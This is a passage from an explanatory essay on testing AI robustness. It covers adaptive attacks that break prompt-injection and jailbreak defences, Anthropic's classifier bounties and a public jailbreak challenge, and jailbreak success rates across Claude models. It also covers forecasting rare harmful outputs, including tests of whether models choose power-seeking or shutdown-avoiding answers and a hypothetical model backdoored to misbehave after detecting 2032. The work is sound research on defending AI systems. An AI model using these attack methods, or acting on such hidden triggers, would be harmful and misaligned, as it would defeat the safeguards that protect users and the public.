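After 2022, a tester could reasonably guess that the next successful attack would use a loop, and most did. But nobody could predict which loops a patched program would still misjudge, and the gift attack did not fit the pattern.

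### Three definitions of robustness

Since no Go program can win every game, Tseng and colleagues needed a standard less strict than perfect play. They propose three.

The first, human robustness, rules out blunders that a person would avoid. The definition uses a hypothetical all-knowing observer who can stop the game at any point and hand some of the program's decisions to a person of ordinary skill. The program is human-robust against a given set of opponents if such a person could never consistently and intentionally get a substantially better result. Because the observer chooses the moment, the person needn't see the danger coming, but the person doesn't get hindsight either. "Consistently" excludes lucky guesses, and "intentionally" excludes accidental successes, such as when a beginner wastes moves capturing stones that were already lost and happens to block a trap.

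Every program in the study failed this test, because an amateur who took over at the right moment could stop the attacks almost every time.

The second, training-compute robustness, is the least compute that anyone would need to train an adversary that wins a chosen share of its games against the program, such as 50%, using no more computation per move than the program does. Tseng and colleagues can only measure an upper limit, because an attack that takes less compute to train may exist. At the 50% level, this robustness can't exceed the compute used to train the program itself, since a copy of the program would win half its games against the original.

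The fresh attack took 1,401 chip-days, under 5% of the program's total of 28,296, but that total consists mostly of KataGo's original training. The nine rounds of defence, together with the adversaries needed for them, took about 6,600 chip-days, so the attack used roughly a fifth as much compute as the defence it defeated. The attacker still has the advantage on this comparison, but a smaller one.

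The adversaries used 600 visits per move and their opponents sometimes used only 512, but this extra search was not the main reason the adversaries won. When Tseng and colleagues cut the adversaries to 64 visits, the gift adversary and the two new attackers from the table's last rows still won between 55% and 91% of games against opponents at 512.

Compute also overstates how hard it is to copy a published attack. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the adversaries' games and then played against KataGo without computer help. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, reports that Pelrine needed more than 20 attempts to win with one cyclic attack at 512 visits, but won with the larger loops on the third attempt at 4,096. The gift attack worked for Pelrine only when KataGo used a single visit. Finding an attack may take thousands of chip-days, but someone with some skill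 can then learn to use it in a few evenings. Time to failure, which Redwood used for its story filter, has the same limitation.

The third definition, inference-compute robustness, concerns how quickly a program overcomes an attack when given more search. Tseng and colleagues compare how fast extra search raises the program's win rate against the adversary with how fast it raises the win rate against a copy of the program whose search stays fixed. If the win rate rises much more slowly against the adversary, search is not correcting the weakness as it should. None of the defended programs did well on this measure against the strongest adversaries, but they did fairly well against the gift attack and the bamboo joints.

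The best evidence that the defences achieved something comes from games with more search. Against the program from the nine rounds, the fresh adversary's win rate fell from 81% at 512 visits to 4% at 4,096, and training the adversary further stopped helping. The original adversary, by contrast, had quickly progressed from beating the undefended KataGo at low search to beating it at high search. Running the defended program at 4,096 visits per move would therefore stop some attacks that work at 512.

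But an attack that has stalled may still improve with more training. The original adversary made little progress for several hundred chip-days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked at high search. Tseng and colleagues say they can't predict whether the fresh adversary would have done the same. The adversary from round nine trained only against KataGo at 512 visits or fewer but still won 42% of its games at 65,536 visits.

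## Language-model safeguards tested by attackers who adapt

Tseng and colleagues tested each defended Go program by training a new attacker against it. Developers of safeguards for language models have rarely tested them as thoroughly. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports that developers usually run a list of old attacks, or a general-purpose attack program that isn't adapted to the defence.

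These safeguards deal with two kinds of attack. In a jailbreak, a user gets a model to give help that its developer trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or document that the model reads, so that the model carries out the attacker's orders while working for someone else. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that produce the forbidden behaviour.

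### Twelve published defences, tested again

Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, retested 12 defences. Their attacks all repeated the same loop of proposing prompts, scoring the results and using the most promising prompts to write the next batch. They ran this loop in four ways. The first used the model's parameters to calculate which changes to the text would help. The second trained a language model to write attacks by rewarding it for successes, and the third had a language model alter the best attacks found so far. The fourth was an online competition with more than 500 human participants. None of these ideas was new, but the team chose and tuned the attack for each defence.

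| Type of defence | Name | Success of automated adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% |
| | RPO | 98% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| | StruQ | Every case tested |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Separate filter | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Above 90% |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
| Hidden check unknown to the attacker | Data Sentinel | Every case tested |
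| | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. MetaSecAlign, for example, let through 2% of a benchmark's fixed attacks. The rates in the table come from different benchmarks, so they can't be used to rank the defences.

On a selected set of scenarios, the human participants as a group succeeded in all of them, automated search succeeded in 69%, and the fixed attacks succeeded in none. The group result shows that somebody can find an attack, but not how often a typical participant would.

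### Why the fixed lists gave the wrong answer

An attack usually gets onto a test list because it worked on an earlier model. Developers know these attacks, and many use them to design or train the defence they later test on the same list. A good score may then mean only that the defence recognises attacks its developers had already seen.

Real attackers will also try something else after a few refusals, which a test using a fixed list of attacks can't reproduce. Nasr and colleagues found that defences with near-zero reported attack success on public benchmarks were often among the easiest to break with new attacks.

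Many of the injections that got past the filters looked like routine office instructions. A filter strict enough to stop them would also block a lot of harmless text. The defences that added instructions to the prompt failed because they didn't measurably change which types of attack worked. Image defences had already failed in much the same way, and Nasr and colleagues think language-model defences are tested less well than image defences were a decade earlier.

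Testers often use a language model to grade whether the target's answers are harmful, and an attack can cause the grader to mark a harmless answer as harmful. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked their successful attacks by hand.

### Cheap attacks, and why one is enough

The team gave its attackers generous computing budgets to find out whether anyone could beat a defence. It left finding the lowest cost of a successful attack for later work. A system can be secure because attacking it is too expensive. Breaking a good cipher, for example, would take more computation than anyone can buy. A defence that a cluster of ordinary processors can break within a day is far less secure, since many attackers can afford to rent such a cluster for a day. They can also reuse a successful attack, because placing a working injection on a thousand web pages costs little more than placing it on one.

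Nasr and colleagues argue that a defence that fails against even one adaptive attack of this form can't be called robust. This follows because robustness is defined by the most damaging attack allowed. At most, a test can, in their words, "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

The human participants produced hundreds of successful attacks on the filters with less feedback than the automated search had. This weakens the objection a developer might raise that the threat model was too generous because the search could see each filter's confidence score, which a commercial service would normally hide. Nasr and colleagues accept that filters can stop unsophisticated attackers, and testing against a fixed list of attacks provides reasonable evidence for that weaker claim if most attackers copy known methods.

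### Filters built from written rules

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has tried to support a narrower claim with much more testing. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe filters meant to stop people from getting detailed help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The filters learn from a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. Explaining high-school chemistry is permitted, for example, and helping someone acquire restricted chemicals is forbidden. The rules become training data as follows:

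1. A language model without refusal training writes requests in each category, then writes answers to them.
2. Another model removes any refusals that slipped in.
3. Programs translate and paraphrase the examples and rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks. A language model also invents new attacks from descriptions of old ones.
4. The developers add a large stock of harmless text, so that the filters learn what to let through.
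5. They train one filter to check the user's request and another to check the answer as the model writes it.

After every token, the second filter estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and stops the answer if the estimate gets too high. If a new danger appears, the developers can edit the rules and generate new examples.

Anthropic built its filters largely by training them on known attacks and their variations, an approach that did badly in the tests by Nasr and colleagues. The case for the filters therefore depends more on how they performed under attack than on how Anthropic built them.

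### What counts as a universal jailbreak

Sharma and colleagues aimed to prevent universal jailbreaks, meaning methods that reliably get detailed harmful information on the vast majority of questions in a subject. They did not try to show that nobody could ever get a forbidden answer. They reason that making a weapon takes many steps and that a non-expert can't tell a wrong answer from a right one, so such a person would need a method that works nearly every time.

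To test for universal jailbreaks, the researchers chose ten questions and had a language model grade each answer against a list of details taken from the answers of a model without safeguards. An answer passed if it scored at least half as well as the unguarded model's, and a universal jailbreak had to pass on all ten questions. This test is stricter than the definition, since a method that answered nine of the ten would arguably cover the vast majority.

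### About 4,720 hours of paid attempts

Anthropic ran the test as a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for the faults they find. It invited 405 people, about 183 of whom actively participated, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Participants knew how the system was designed. After submitting a report, they learned which answers had passed and could try once more.

None of the 113 reports passed on all ten questions, and nine passed on more than six. When Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report passed on more than five questions, and no participant passed on more than six with all their reports combined.

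Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours attacking the safeguards, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The interval is wide because nobody timed the work directly. The team counted blocks of time with activity in the usage logs, then adjusted the totals using hours reported in a paid survey. They warn that participants may have overstated their hours. The estimate also counts an hour from a newcomer the same as an hour from an expert. Participants who reached the half-detail mark on a question had already earned the payment for it, so they had little reason to look for a stronger attack.

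One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but the cause was an error in the surrounding software, which let up to 128 more tokens through after the filter had flagged an answer. Sharma and colleagues don't count this against the filters. It would count against a claim about the whole system, because an attacker benefits whichever part fails.

In most of the strongest reports, participants took advantage of the grading. Some rephrased a question until it was nearly harmless, and others got very long answers that happened to include enough of the listed details. The results may therefore overstate how much useful help participants got.

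Sharma and colleagues also illustrate how much partial success might help an attacker. If a project has ten independent steps and the attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer on each, the chance of getting detailed answers on all ten is only 0.6%. They assume the steps are equally hard, but in the bounty four reports passed on the hardest question and more than 30 on the easiest. An attacker might also find the missing steps elsewhere.

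The system in this test refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website, too much for Anthropic to have sold it. The team then built a cheaper and less strict version, which covered chemical weapons. On a fixed set of automatically generated attacks, it cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. It refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary conversations and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. These refusal and running-cost figures are often quoted beside the 4,720 hours, which came from the stricter system.

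### A universal jailbreak within a week

In February 2025, Anthropic let the public attack a filtered version of Claude with eight questions about chemical weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's web page about the research, reports that nobody passed all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. One of them used a universal jailbreak, and another used a method that Anthropic considered borderline. The company counted 339 participants who passed at least one question, and estimated that they spent 3,700 hours on the test.

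The public had some advantages over a real attacker. Participants learned at once from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, and Anthropic left the filters unchanged all week. In normal operation, the company could investigate accounts that keep setting off the filters and retrain the filters on what it finds.

The earlier bounty had not ruled out a result like this. If universal jailbreaks turn up at a steady rate, finding none in 4,720 hours puts that rate below about one per 1,600 hours, by the rule of three. Using the low estimate of 3,242 hours, the limit is one per 1,100. The week of public testing produced one in 3,700 hours, a rate well below both limits even before allowing for the less strict filters.

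### The second generation

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of attack that beat the original design in further testing. Some split a forbidden request into harmless-looking pieces. Others got the model to disguise its answer so that it looked harmless to a filter that couldn't see the question. Both exploited the use of separate filters for requests and answers.

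These attacks also made the model less capable. On a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74% normally, but 32% under one attack and 49% under another. A jailbreak can therefore succeed and still produce poor advice. Cunningham and colleagues find this only slightly reassuring, because the difference between the two attacks suggests that others might reduce the model's capability less.

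The researchers replaced the two filters with a single "exchange" filter that checks each answer together with the question. To save money, they then put a cheap filter in front of it to pick out suspicious conversations. In the final version, this first filter is a probe, a simple formula applied to signals that the model already produces while writing. It passed about 5.5% of traffic to the more expensive filter.

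The table compares the four systems. A "serious failure" is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The confidence intervals are calculated from the counts and assume that each attempt is independent.

| System | Attempts | Serious failures | Failures per million attempts (95% interval) | Relative computing cost | Ordinary requests refused |
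|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original design, rebuilt | 695,000 | 13 | 19 (10–32) | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange filter | 226,000 | 2 | 9 (1–32) | 150% | 0.038% |
| Cheap filter first | 569,000 | 5 | 9 (3–21) | 28% | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 5 (0.1–28) | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The savings are large, with Anthropic estimating that the final system adds only about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4. The size of the improvement in refusals depends on the baseline. Anthropic reports an 87% drop from the first paper's rate of 0.38%, but the original design had a refusal rate of only 0.073% when the company rebuilt it for these tests, so the drop from that baseline is smaller.

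Cunningham and colleagues call the final system the most robust of the four, but its one failure is too few to establish that, since the interval for its failure rate includes the best estimates for the other three. The three newer systems together had 8 serious failures in 993,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the original design. This comparison is better evidence that checking questions and answers together helps, though the rounds also differed in their questions, rewards and underlying models.

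Participants spent about 1,736 hours on the final system and found no universal jailbreak. If such jailbreaks were as easy to find as in the public test, at one per 3,700 hours, there would still be a 63% chance of finding none in that time.

The third system shows the risk of relying on bounties alone. Bounty participants found no universal jailbreak for it either, but Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts working outside the bounty did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

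### The claim that this evidence supports

A defensible claim about the final system is roughly that, by January 2026, paid testers had spent about 1,736 hours attacking Claude Sonnet 4.5 behind these filters without finding a single method that got answers to eight chosen questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

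That claim doesn't cover fraud, computer crime, or someone who needs only one answer. Even within the test, one method got answers to more than five of the eight questions. Anthropic also chose the questions and the pass mark for its own product, although outside bodies, including the UK's AI Security Institute, attacked some versions.

A claim with these limits is still more useful than a near-zero score on a fixed list of attacks, because the testers could study the system and change their methods, and they had a financial incentive. A reader can also see what would refute the claim, or ask for more hours of testing. But the claim describes what earlier testers failed to do, so predicting what later attackers will achieve requires further assumptions.

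### Newer models are not always harder to attack

A result for one model may not hold for the next. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested three Anthropic models on 7,826 harmful requests. The first edition covered Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, and a revision added Fable 5.1. An uncensored language model wrote the attacks. Five models from different companies judged the answers, and an answer counted as a jailbreak only if at least four rated it harmful.

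All three models faced two kinds of attack. In a tree search, the attacker tries several prompts, drops the weak ones and refines the rest based on the target's replies. In a persuasion attack, the attacker has one attempt to make the request seem more acceptable.

| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
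| Both together | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| Attempts that got any reply | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |
| Tree search, counting only replies | 10.13% | 9.74% | 12.07% |
| Persuasion, counting only replies | 3.07% | 0.69% | 9.50% |

Fable 5 did better than Opus 4.8 overall, and its successor did worse than both. Most of Fable 5's advantage under tree search came from not replying to nearly half the attempts. When it did reply, the search succeeded about as often as against Opus 4.8. Under persuasion, the differences between the models remained when only answered requests were counted.

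The change from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 is less certain than it looks in the table, because Franco used a newer attacker model for Fable 5.1. Franco argues that a stronger attacker should have raised success rates fairly evenly, whereas persuasion became about 18 times as successful and some other rates fell. This argument is plausible but not decisive, because a persuasion attack depends on one well-written message, and an attacker that writes better might gain more there than in a search with many tries. Franco has not run the new attacker against Fable 5, which would settle the question. The ranking of Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1 also reverses if only one or two judges have to agree.

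Robustness also improved on some subjects and worsened on others. Under tree search, the success rate on child-safety requests fell from 18.6% for Opus 4.8 to 10.2% for Fable 5 and 5.5% for Fable 5.1. On requests for psychological manipulation, the two attacks together succeeded 45.6% of the time against Fable 5.1, the highest rate for any narrow subject in the study. Results were mixed even between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, which faced the same attacker. The tree-search success rate on cybersecurity requests fell from 11.4% for Opus 4.8 to 0.6% for Fable 5, but Fable 5 did worst of the three models on misinformation, so a company that chose it for its overall score could have ended up with the weakest model for its own purpose.

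Franco also ran about 47,000 fixed-template attacks, such as encoded text and stock role-play, against each of the two older models. They succeeded 0.17% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 0.04% against Fable 5. A tester who used only these attacks would have reported that both models were nearly secure. The adaptive attacks were not much harder to carry out, since about half the successful tree searches against the Fable models worked at the first step.

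These rates are for the models without the filters and monitoring that Anthropic may add in its own products, so they are a poor guide to how often attacks on those products would succeed. They also can't be compared with the bounty results.

### Safeguards that change after release

Fable 5 also shows how quickly a deployed safeguard can change. When Anthropic released it on June 9, 2026, filters passed suspicious requests to the less capable Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that this would affect less than 5% of sessions on average and that some of the requests passed on would be harmless.

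Three days later, the US government ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and its less restricted twin, Mythos 5. Anthropic shut both models down for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company says it understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak. The demonstration the company reviewed had turned up a few minor, known software flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. Testers had spent thousands of hours on the safeguards before release without finding a universal jailbreak, and the company suspected that no model could yet resist every attack.

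The reported jailbreak doesn't contradict that test result, because a method can work on a few tasks without being universal. Anthropic's claim was about methods that unlock a wide range of abilities, whereas the government acted on one that, by the company's account, unlocked very little. Anthropic has since published a list of the harms that Fable 5's cybersecurity filters are and are not meant to stop, along with a draft scale for rating jailbreaks. SecurityBrief UK reports that the draft counts a jailbreak as severe only if it goes beyond what is already widely available or greatly reduces the skill, time or resources an attacker needs. These criteria make a claim easier to check, but a jailbreak's rating will change as other tools improve.

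The Commerce Department lifted the controls, and access began to return on July 1 (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). By then Anthropic had added a filter that blocks the reported technique "in over 99% of cases" (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*). That figure applies to one known attack, like KataGo's record against the adversary it had trained on. Even for that attack, if each attempt had a 1% chance of success, someone who made a hundred independent attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, unless the company noticed and closed the account. Someone who altered the technique might do better. Anthropic runs a continuing bounty for universal jailbreaks, which gives outsiders a reason to report what they find.

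In August the company relaxed a different set of filters, those for biology. According to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026), it cut the number of biology requests that Fable 5 blocked by about 85% because too many of the blocked requests were harmless. Fable 5 still refused work with possible military uses in fields such as virology and toxicology. The looser filters may stop dangerous requests just as well, but the thousands of hours of testing before June aren't evidence of that, because the testers attacked the stricter version.

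## Forecasting rare harmful answers from small tests

A bounty that turns up no universal jailbreak doesn't show how many more attempts it would take to find one. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare behaviors* gives the example of a jailbreaking technique that fails thousands of times in testing but works after about a million attempts in real use. Testers who only count successes can't distinguish this technique from one that never works, because both score zero, and the rule of three gives only an upper limit on its success rate. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured how close each failed attempt came to succeeding and used the closest ones to predict what would happen over many more attempts.

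If such forecasts work, the frequency of failures can be predictable even when individual failures are not. Engineers similarly estimate the height of a hundred-year flood from a few decades of river records, so they can decide how high to build a flood wall without knowing when the flood will come.

### Measuring near misses

Because a language model chooses its words partly at random, a query that usually gets a refusal may occasionally get a harmful answer. Jones and colleagues define a query's elicitation probability, *p*, as the chance that a single answer to it shows a chosen behaviour, such as giving instructions for making a poison. A test with one answer per query records only whether that answer showed the behaviour, whereas the elicitation probability also distinguishes a query that works once in a thousand tries from one that works once in a billion.

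Suppose users will send *n* queries after release, with elicitation probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ. Jones and colleagues forecast three quantities:

- The worst-query risk is the highest of these probabilities. It describes the most effective jailbreak among the *n* attempts.
- The behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose probability exceeds a chosen threshold, such as 50%.
- The aggregate risk is the chance of at least one harmful answer if the model answers every query once. It equals 1 − ∏(1 − *p*ᵢ), where ∏ means multiplying the terms for all *n* queries.

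The aggregate risk can be high while the worst-query risk is low. If each of 300,000 queries has a one-in-100,000 chance of a harmful answer, the worst-query risk is 0.001% but the aggregate risk is 95%. Jones and colleagues found cases like this in their data.

An attacker can also repeat one request many times, and their success then depends on how the chance of a harmful answer varies between requests. Suppose two models each give harmful answers to 1% of forbidden requests on a single try. With the first model, every request has a 1% chance of working. With the second, one request in a hundred always works and the others never do. After a thousand tries per request, the attacker gets harmful answers to nearly all the requests from the first model but only 1% from the second. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues,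 2026) models this variation with a standard family of curves. Its method used 100 samples to predict the success rate after 1,000 attempts, with an average error 86% lower than a simpler method's.

### Fitting a line to ten scores

The highest elicitation probability tends to rise as more queries arrive. Jones and colleagues looked for a scale on which it rises in a straight line, which they could then extend:

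1. Measure *p* for each of *m* test queries.
2. Convert each *p* to a score, *ψ* = −ln(−ln *p*).
3. Take the ten highest scores and estimate how rare each one is. The highest of 1,000 scores stands for about one query in 1,000, the next for two in 1,000, and so on.
4. Let *S*(*ψ*) be the share of queries that score above *ψ*. Fit a straight line, ln *S*(*ψ*) = *aψ* + *b*, through the ten points.
5. To forecast the highest score among *n* queries, set *S* to 1/*n* and solve the equation, which gives *ψ* = −(ln *n* + *b*)/*a*.
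6. Convert the score back to a probability, *p* = exp(−exp(−*ψ*)).

The slope *a* is negative because fewer queries reach the higher scores, so the forecast rises with *n*. On this scale, each tenfold increase in queries divides −ln *p* by the same factor.

For example, suppose the highest *p* is one in a million among 100 queries and one in 10,000 among 1,000 queries. Then −ln *p* has shrunk by a third, and it is forecast to shrink by a third again each time the number of queries grows tenfold.

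| Queries | −ln *p* | Score *ψ* | Highest *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.8 | −2.63 | 0.0001% (measured) |
| 1,000 | 9.2 | −2.22 | 0.01% (measured) |
| 10,000 | 6.1 | −1.81 | 0.2% (forecast) |
| 100,000 | 4.1 | −1.41 | 1.7% (forecast) |

The double logarithm keeps every forecast below 100%, whereas a single logarithm would not. The measured *p* rose a hundredfold between the first two rows. With a single logarithm, that rise would repeat with every tenfold increase in queries, giving 1% at 10,000 queries, 100% at 100,000 and an impossible 10,000% at a million.

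Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record highs and lows, gives a reason to expect a straight line. Under fairly general conditions, the highest value in a large sample follows one of three types of curve, whatever distribution the sample came from. For one of them, the Gumbel curve, *S*(*ψ*) = 1 − exp(−*ε*), where *ε* = exp(−(*ψ* − *μ*)/*β*) and *μ* and *β* are constants. At high scores *ε* is tiny, so *S* is almost equal to *ε* and ln *S* is close to −(*ψ* − *μ*)/*β*, which is a straight line in *ψ*.

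The theory doesn't determine which of the three curves applies to elicitation scores. Jones and colleagues argue for the Gumbel by analogy with the training of language models, where error falls by a steady factor as developers multiply the computing power. Picking the best of *n* queries is a little like training for *n* steps. The analogy makes the straight line worth trying, but the case for it depends on how accurate the forecasts were.

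### Forecasts of dangerous instructions

Jones and colleagues chose 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each one, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without refusal training wrote 100,000 queries meant to draw out the answer. The team removed queries that already contained the key word of the answer, since a real attacker wouldn't know it. They made forecasts from test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries and checked them against separate sets of 10,000 to 90,000.

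For comparison, they fitted a bell curve to all the test scores and extended its tail. The table gives the average error of both methods in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten. The last two rows come from an experiment on misaligned choices, such as seeking power.

| Forecast | Line through ten highest scores | Bell curve through all scores |
|---|---|---|
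| Worst-query risk, dangerous instructions | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency, dangerous instructions | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk, dangerous instructions | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Worst-query risk, misaligned choices | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Behaviour frequency, misaligned choices | 1.0 | 4.1 |

The line's forecast of worst-query risk for dangerous instructions was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is.

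If the 72% and the average error of 1.7 cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have been wrong by a factor of more than 2,000 on average. The average error fell from 2.0 with 100 test queries to 1.3 with 1,000.

Most of these experiments used the probability that the model would produce one fixed sentence containing the dangerous detail. This takes little compute to calculate, but a model can give the same instructions in many other words. Jones and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which they sampled 100 or 500 answers to each query and checked whether each one contained the key word. Their forecasts for up to 10,000 queries were wrong by a factor of about 1.5 on average, compared with about 3 when they assumed that *p* would never rise above its highest value in the test. When *p* stayed below 50% in the test but passed it in the larger set,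 the forecast predicted this 75% of the time.

### Power-seeking choices and automated red teaming

The method can also apply without an attacker, when a system prompt unintentionally makes a model behave badly. Companies use system prompts to adapt a language model to a job, with standing instructions that might tell it to act as a health adviser or a sales assistant. Jones and colleagues generated about 100,000 system prompts and asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet questions with two possible answers, one of them misaligned. The questions covered gaining power, avoiding shutdown, and moving the model's parameters or other important information elsewhere. For example, they asked whether the model would resist a temporary shutdown for an update.

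Developers need a forecast most when no system prompt in the test has made the misaligned answer more than 50% likely. In those cases, the line's forecast of the highest probability was off by an average of 14 percentage points, and the bell curve's by 18. When Jones and colleagues combined scores over sets of ten questions, the two methods did about equally well. They warn that multiple-choice answers may not reflect what a model does in open-ended work.

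They also tested whether forecasts could help a red team spend its budget. The team could use Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write attacks, or get 10 to 100 times as many from the cheaper Claude 3.5 Haiku. Forecasts from a small sample of each model's attacks identified the better option in 63% of 223 comparisons. Always choosing the option that won more often would have been right 54% of the time. Accuracy rose to 79% when the options differed by more than a factor of 100, which is when the choice matters most. The forecasts could usefully save a red team money, but they are too unreliable for deciding whether a model is safe to release.

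### What the forecast assumes

Test and deployment queries must come from the same source. Jones and colleagues ensured this by splitting a single pool of queries. Their simulated attackers also didn't adapt their queries to the target's earlier answers. A line fitted to such queries would not describe the attempts of adaptive attackers like those Nasr and colleagues studied.

The worst-query risk, the highest *p* in a random sample, is therefore not the worst case that defines robustness. In the worked example, the line reaches 50% at about 2.4 billion queries, but an attacker who searches well could find a query with that risk much sooner. The line also keeps rising towards 100% as *n* grows, so taken literally, it forecasts that the model is not robust and estimates how many random attempts it would take to show this.

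Forecasting also requires someone to specify the behaviour before the test. A developer who has fitted lines for 19 questions can't use them to forecast the answers to a twentieth. Finding harms that nobody has thought to measure is a separate problem.

Ten points are few for such a long extrapolation. If the highest *p* among the 1,000 queries in the worked example had been one in 100,000 instead of one in 10,000, the forecast for 100,000 queries would have been 0.03% instead of 1.7%. A ten-point fit depends less on any one query than this two-point example does, but Jones and colleagues acknowledge that chance differences between test sets affect their forecasts.

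*Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) shows that a small sample of extreme scores can mislead. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to a model's inputs seemed to change how quickly its highest toxicity scores tailed off. That estimate used the top 100 scores, ten times as many as Jones and colleagues fit, and it passed a standard check of how well the curve matched the data. With 30,000 prompts, the effect shrank about thirtyfold. Jones and colleagues have less to estimate, because they assume the type of curve and fit only the line's slope and height. Zhou's larger sample also gives their assumption some support, since the toxicity scores of four small models had tails close to the Gumbel type after Zhou rescaled them.

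### Too low for all eleven models

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested the forecast on real messages to chatbots that were labelled as toxic in a dataset. They measured the probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest probability was too low for all eleven open models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, a forecast from 250 prompts for another 2,050, only about eight times as many, was too low by a factor of about 60. These results show that the method can consistently underestimate the highest probability on natural prompts, though they aren't an exact replication because the models and the behaviour were different.

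Schwarzer and Niekum divide the error into three parts. The first is noise from the random choice of test queries, which usually makes the forecast slightly too high. This fits Jones and colleagues' finding that their forecasts were more often too high than too low. The second arises because the true scores may curve away from the line in either direction. The third arises when the test happens to contain no queries of a rare but dangerous kind, and it always makes the forecast too low.

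They tested this last problem on a model that had to keep a password secret. Of the prompts, 0.32% contained strings of text that a program had optimised to extract the password. A test of 44 prompts has about an 87% chance of containing none of these, while a deployment of 891 prompts has about a 94% chance of containing at least one. All the prompts come from the same source, so the main assumption holds, but the line usually describes only the ordinary ones. Schwarzer and Niekum point out that no forecasting method can overcome this when a model's behaviour on common prompts reveals little about its behaviour on rare ones.

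Their remedy was to train the model so that a line through its highest test scores would predict its highest deployment scores, while blocking updates that would improve the prediction by raising the risk. In the password experiment, this reduced the squared forecast error about 60-fold and made leaks far less likely. A version meant to change the model as little as possible improved the forecast for 33 of 40 sets of toxic prompts. The block was necessary because, in a run without it, the forecasts improved a great deal but the highest chance of a leak rose from about 11% to over 50%.

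### Estimating rare events without waiting for them

The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, had earlier studied a related problem in *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*. The paper describes a "catastrophe detector", a program that can determine whether an action proposed by a model would cause large-scale harm. The task is to estimate how often the model would trigger the detector, even if that is too rare to observe by sampling. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, gives the example of a model that behaves well until it detects that the year is 2032. Such a model might produce no near misses beforehand, in which case Jones and colleagues' method would have nothing to extrapolate from.

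*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) started with a much simpler case, which was how often models with one, two or four layers would output a particular token after a random string of tokens. The true probabilities, measured with about 4.3 billion samples, lay between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times, so random sampling would usually not have produced the token even once.

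One approach, importance sampling, draws inputs from an altered source in which the rare output is more common, then corrects for the change. If the altered source produces an input 1,000 times as often as the original, each rare output from that input counts as a thousandth of an occurrence. The other approach, activation extrapolation, uses the model's internal signals. Its best version splits each of the 65,536 recorded sets of signals into two parts and combines every first part with every second part. This gives about 4.3 billion artificial samples, but they are accurate only if the two parts are independent.

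Both approaches beat random sampling, and importance sampling did better. Wu and Hilton remained interested in the approach based on the model's internal signals because importance sampling has to find inputs that cause the failure, which may be impossible. For example, a model might output a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code computed from its input. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a given code, but anyone can easily estimate the code's probability by treating the output as random. Training a model to lower an importance-sampling estimate is also essentially ordinary adversarial training, whereas training it to lower an estimate based on internal signals might reduce failures that no search can find. In 2025, Hilton still considered methods that look inside the model more promising.

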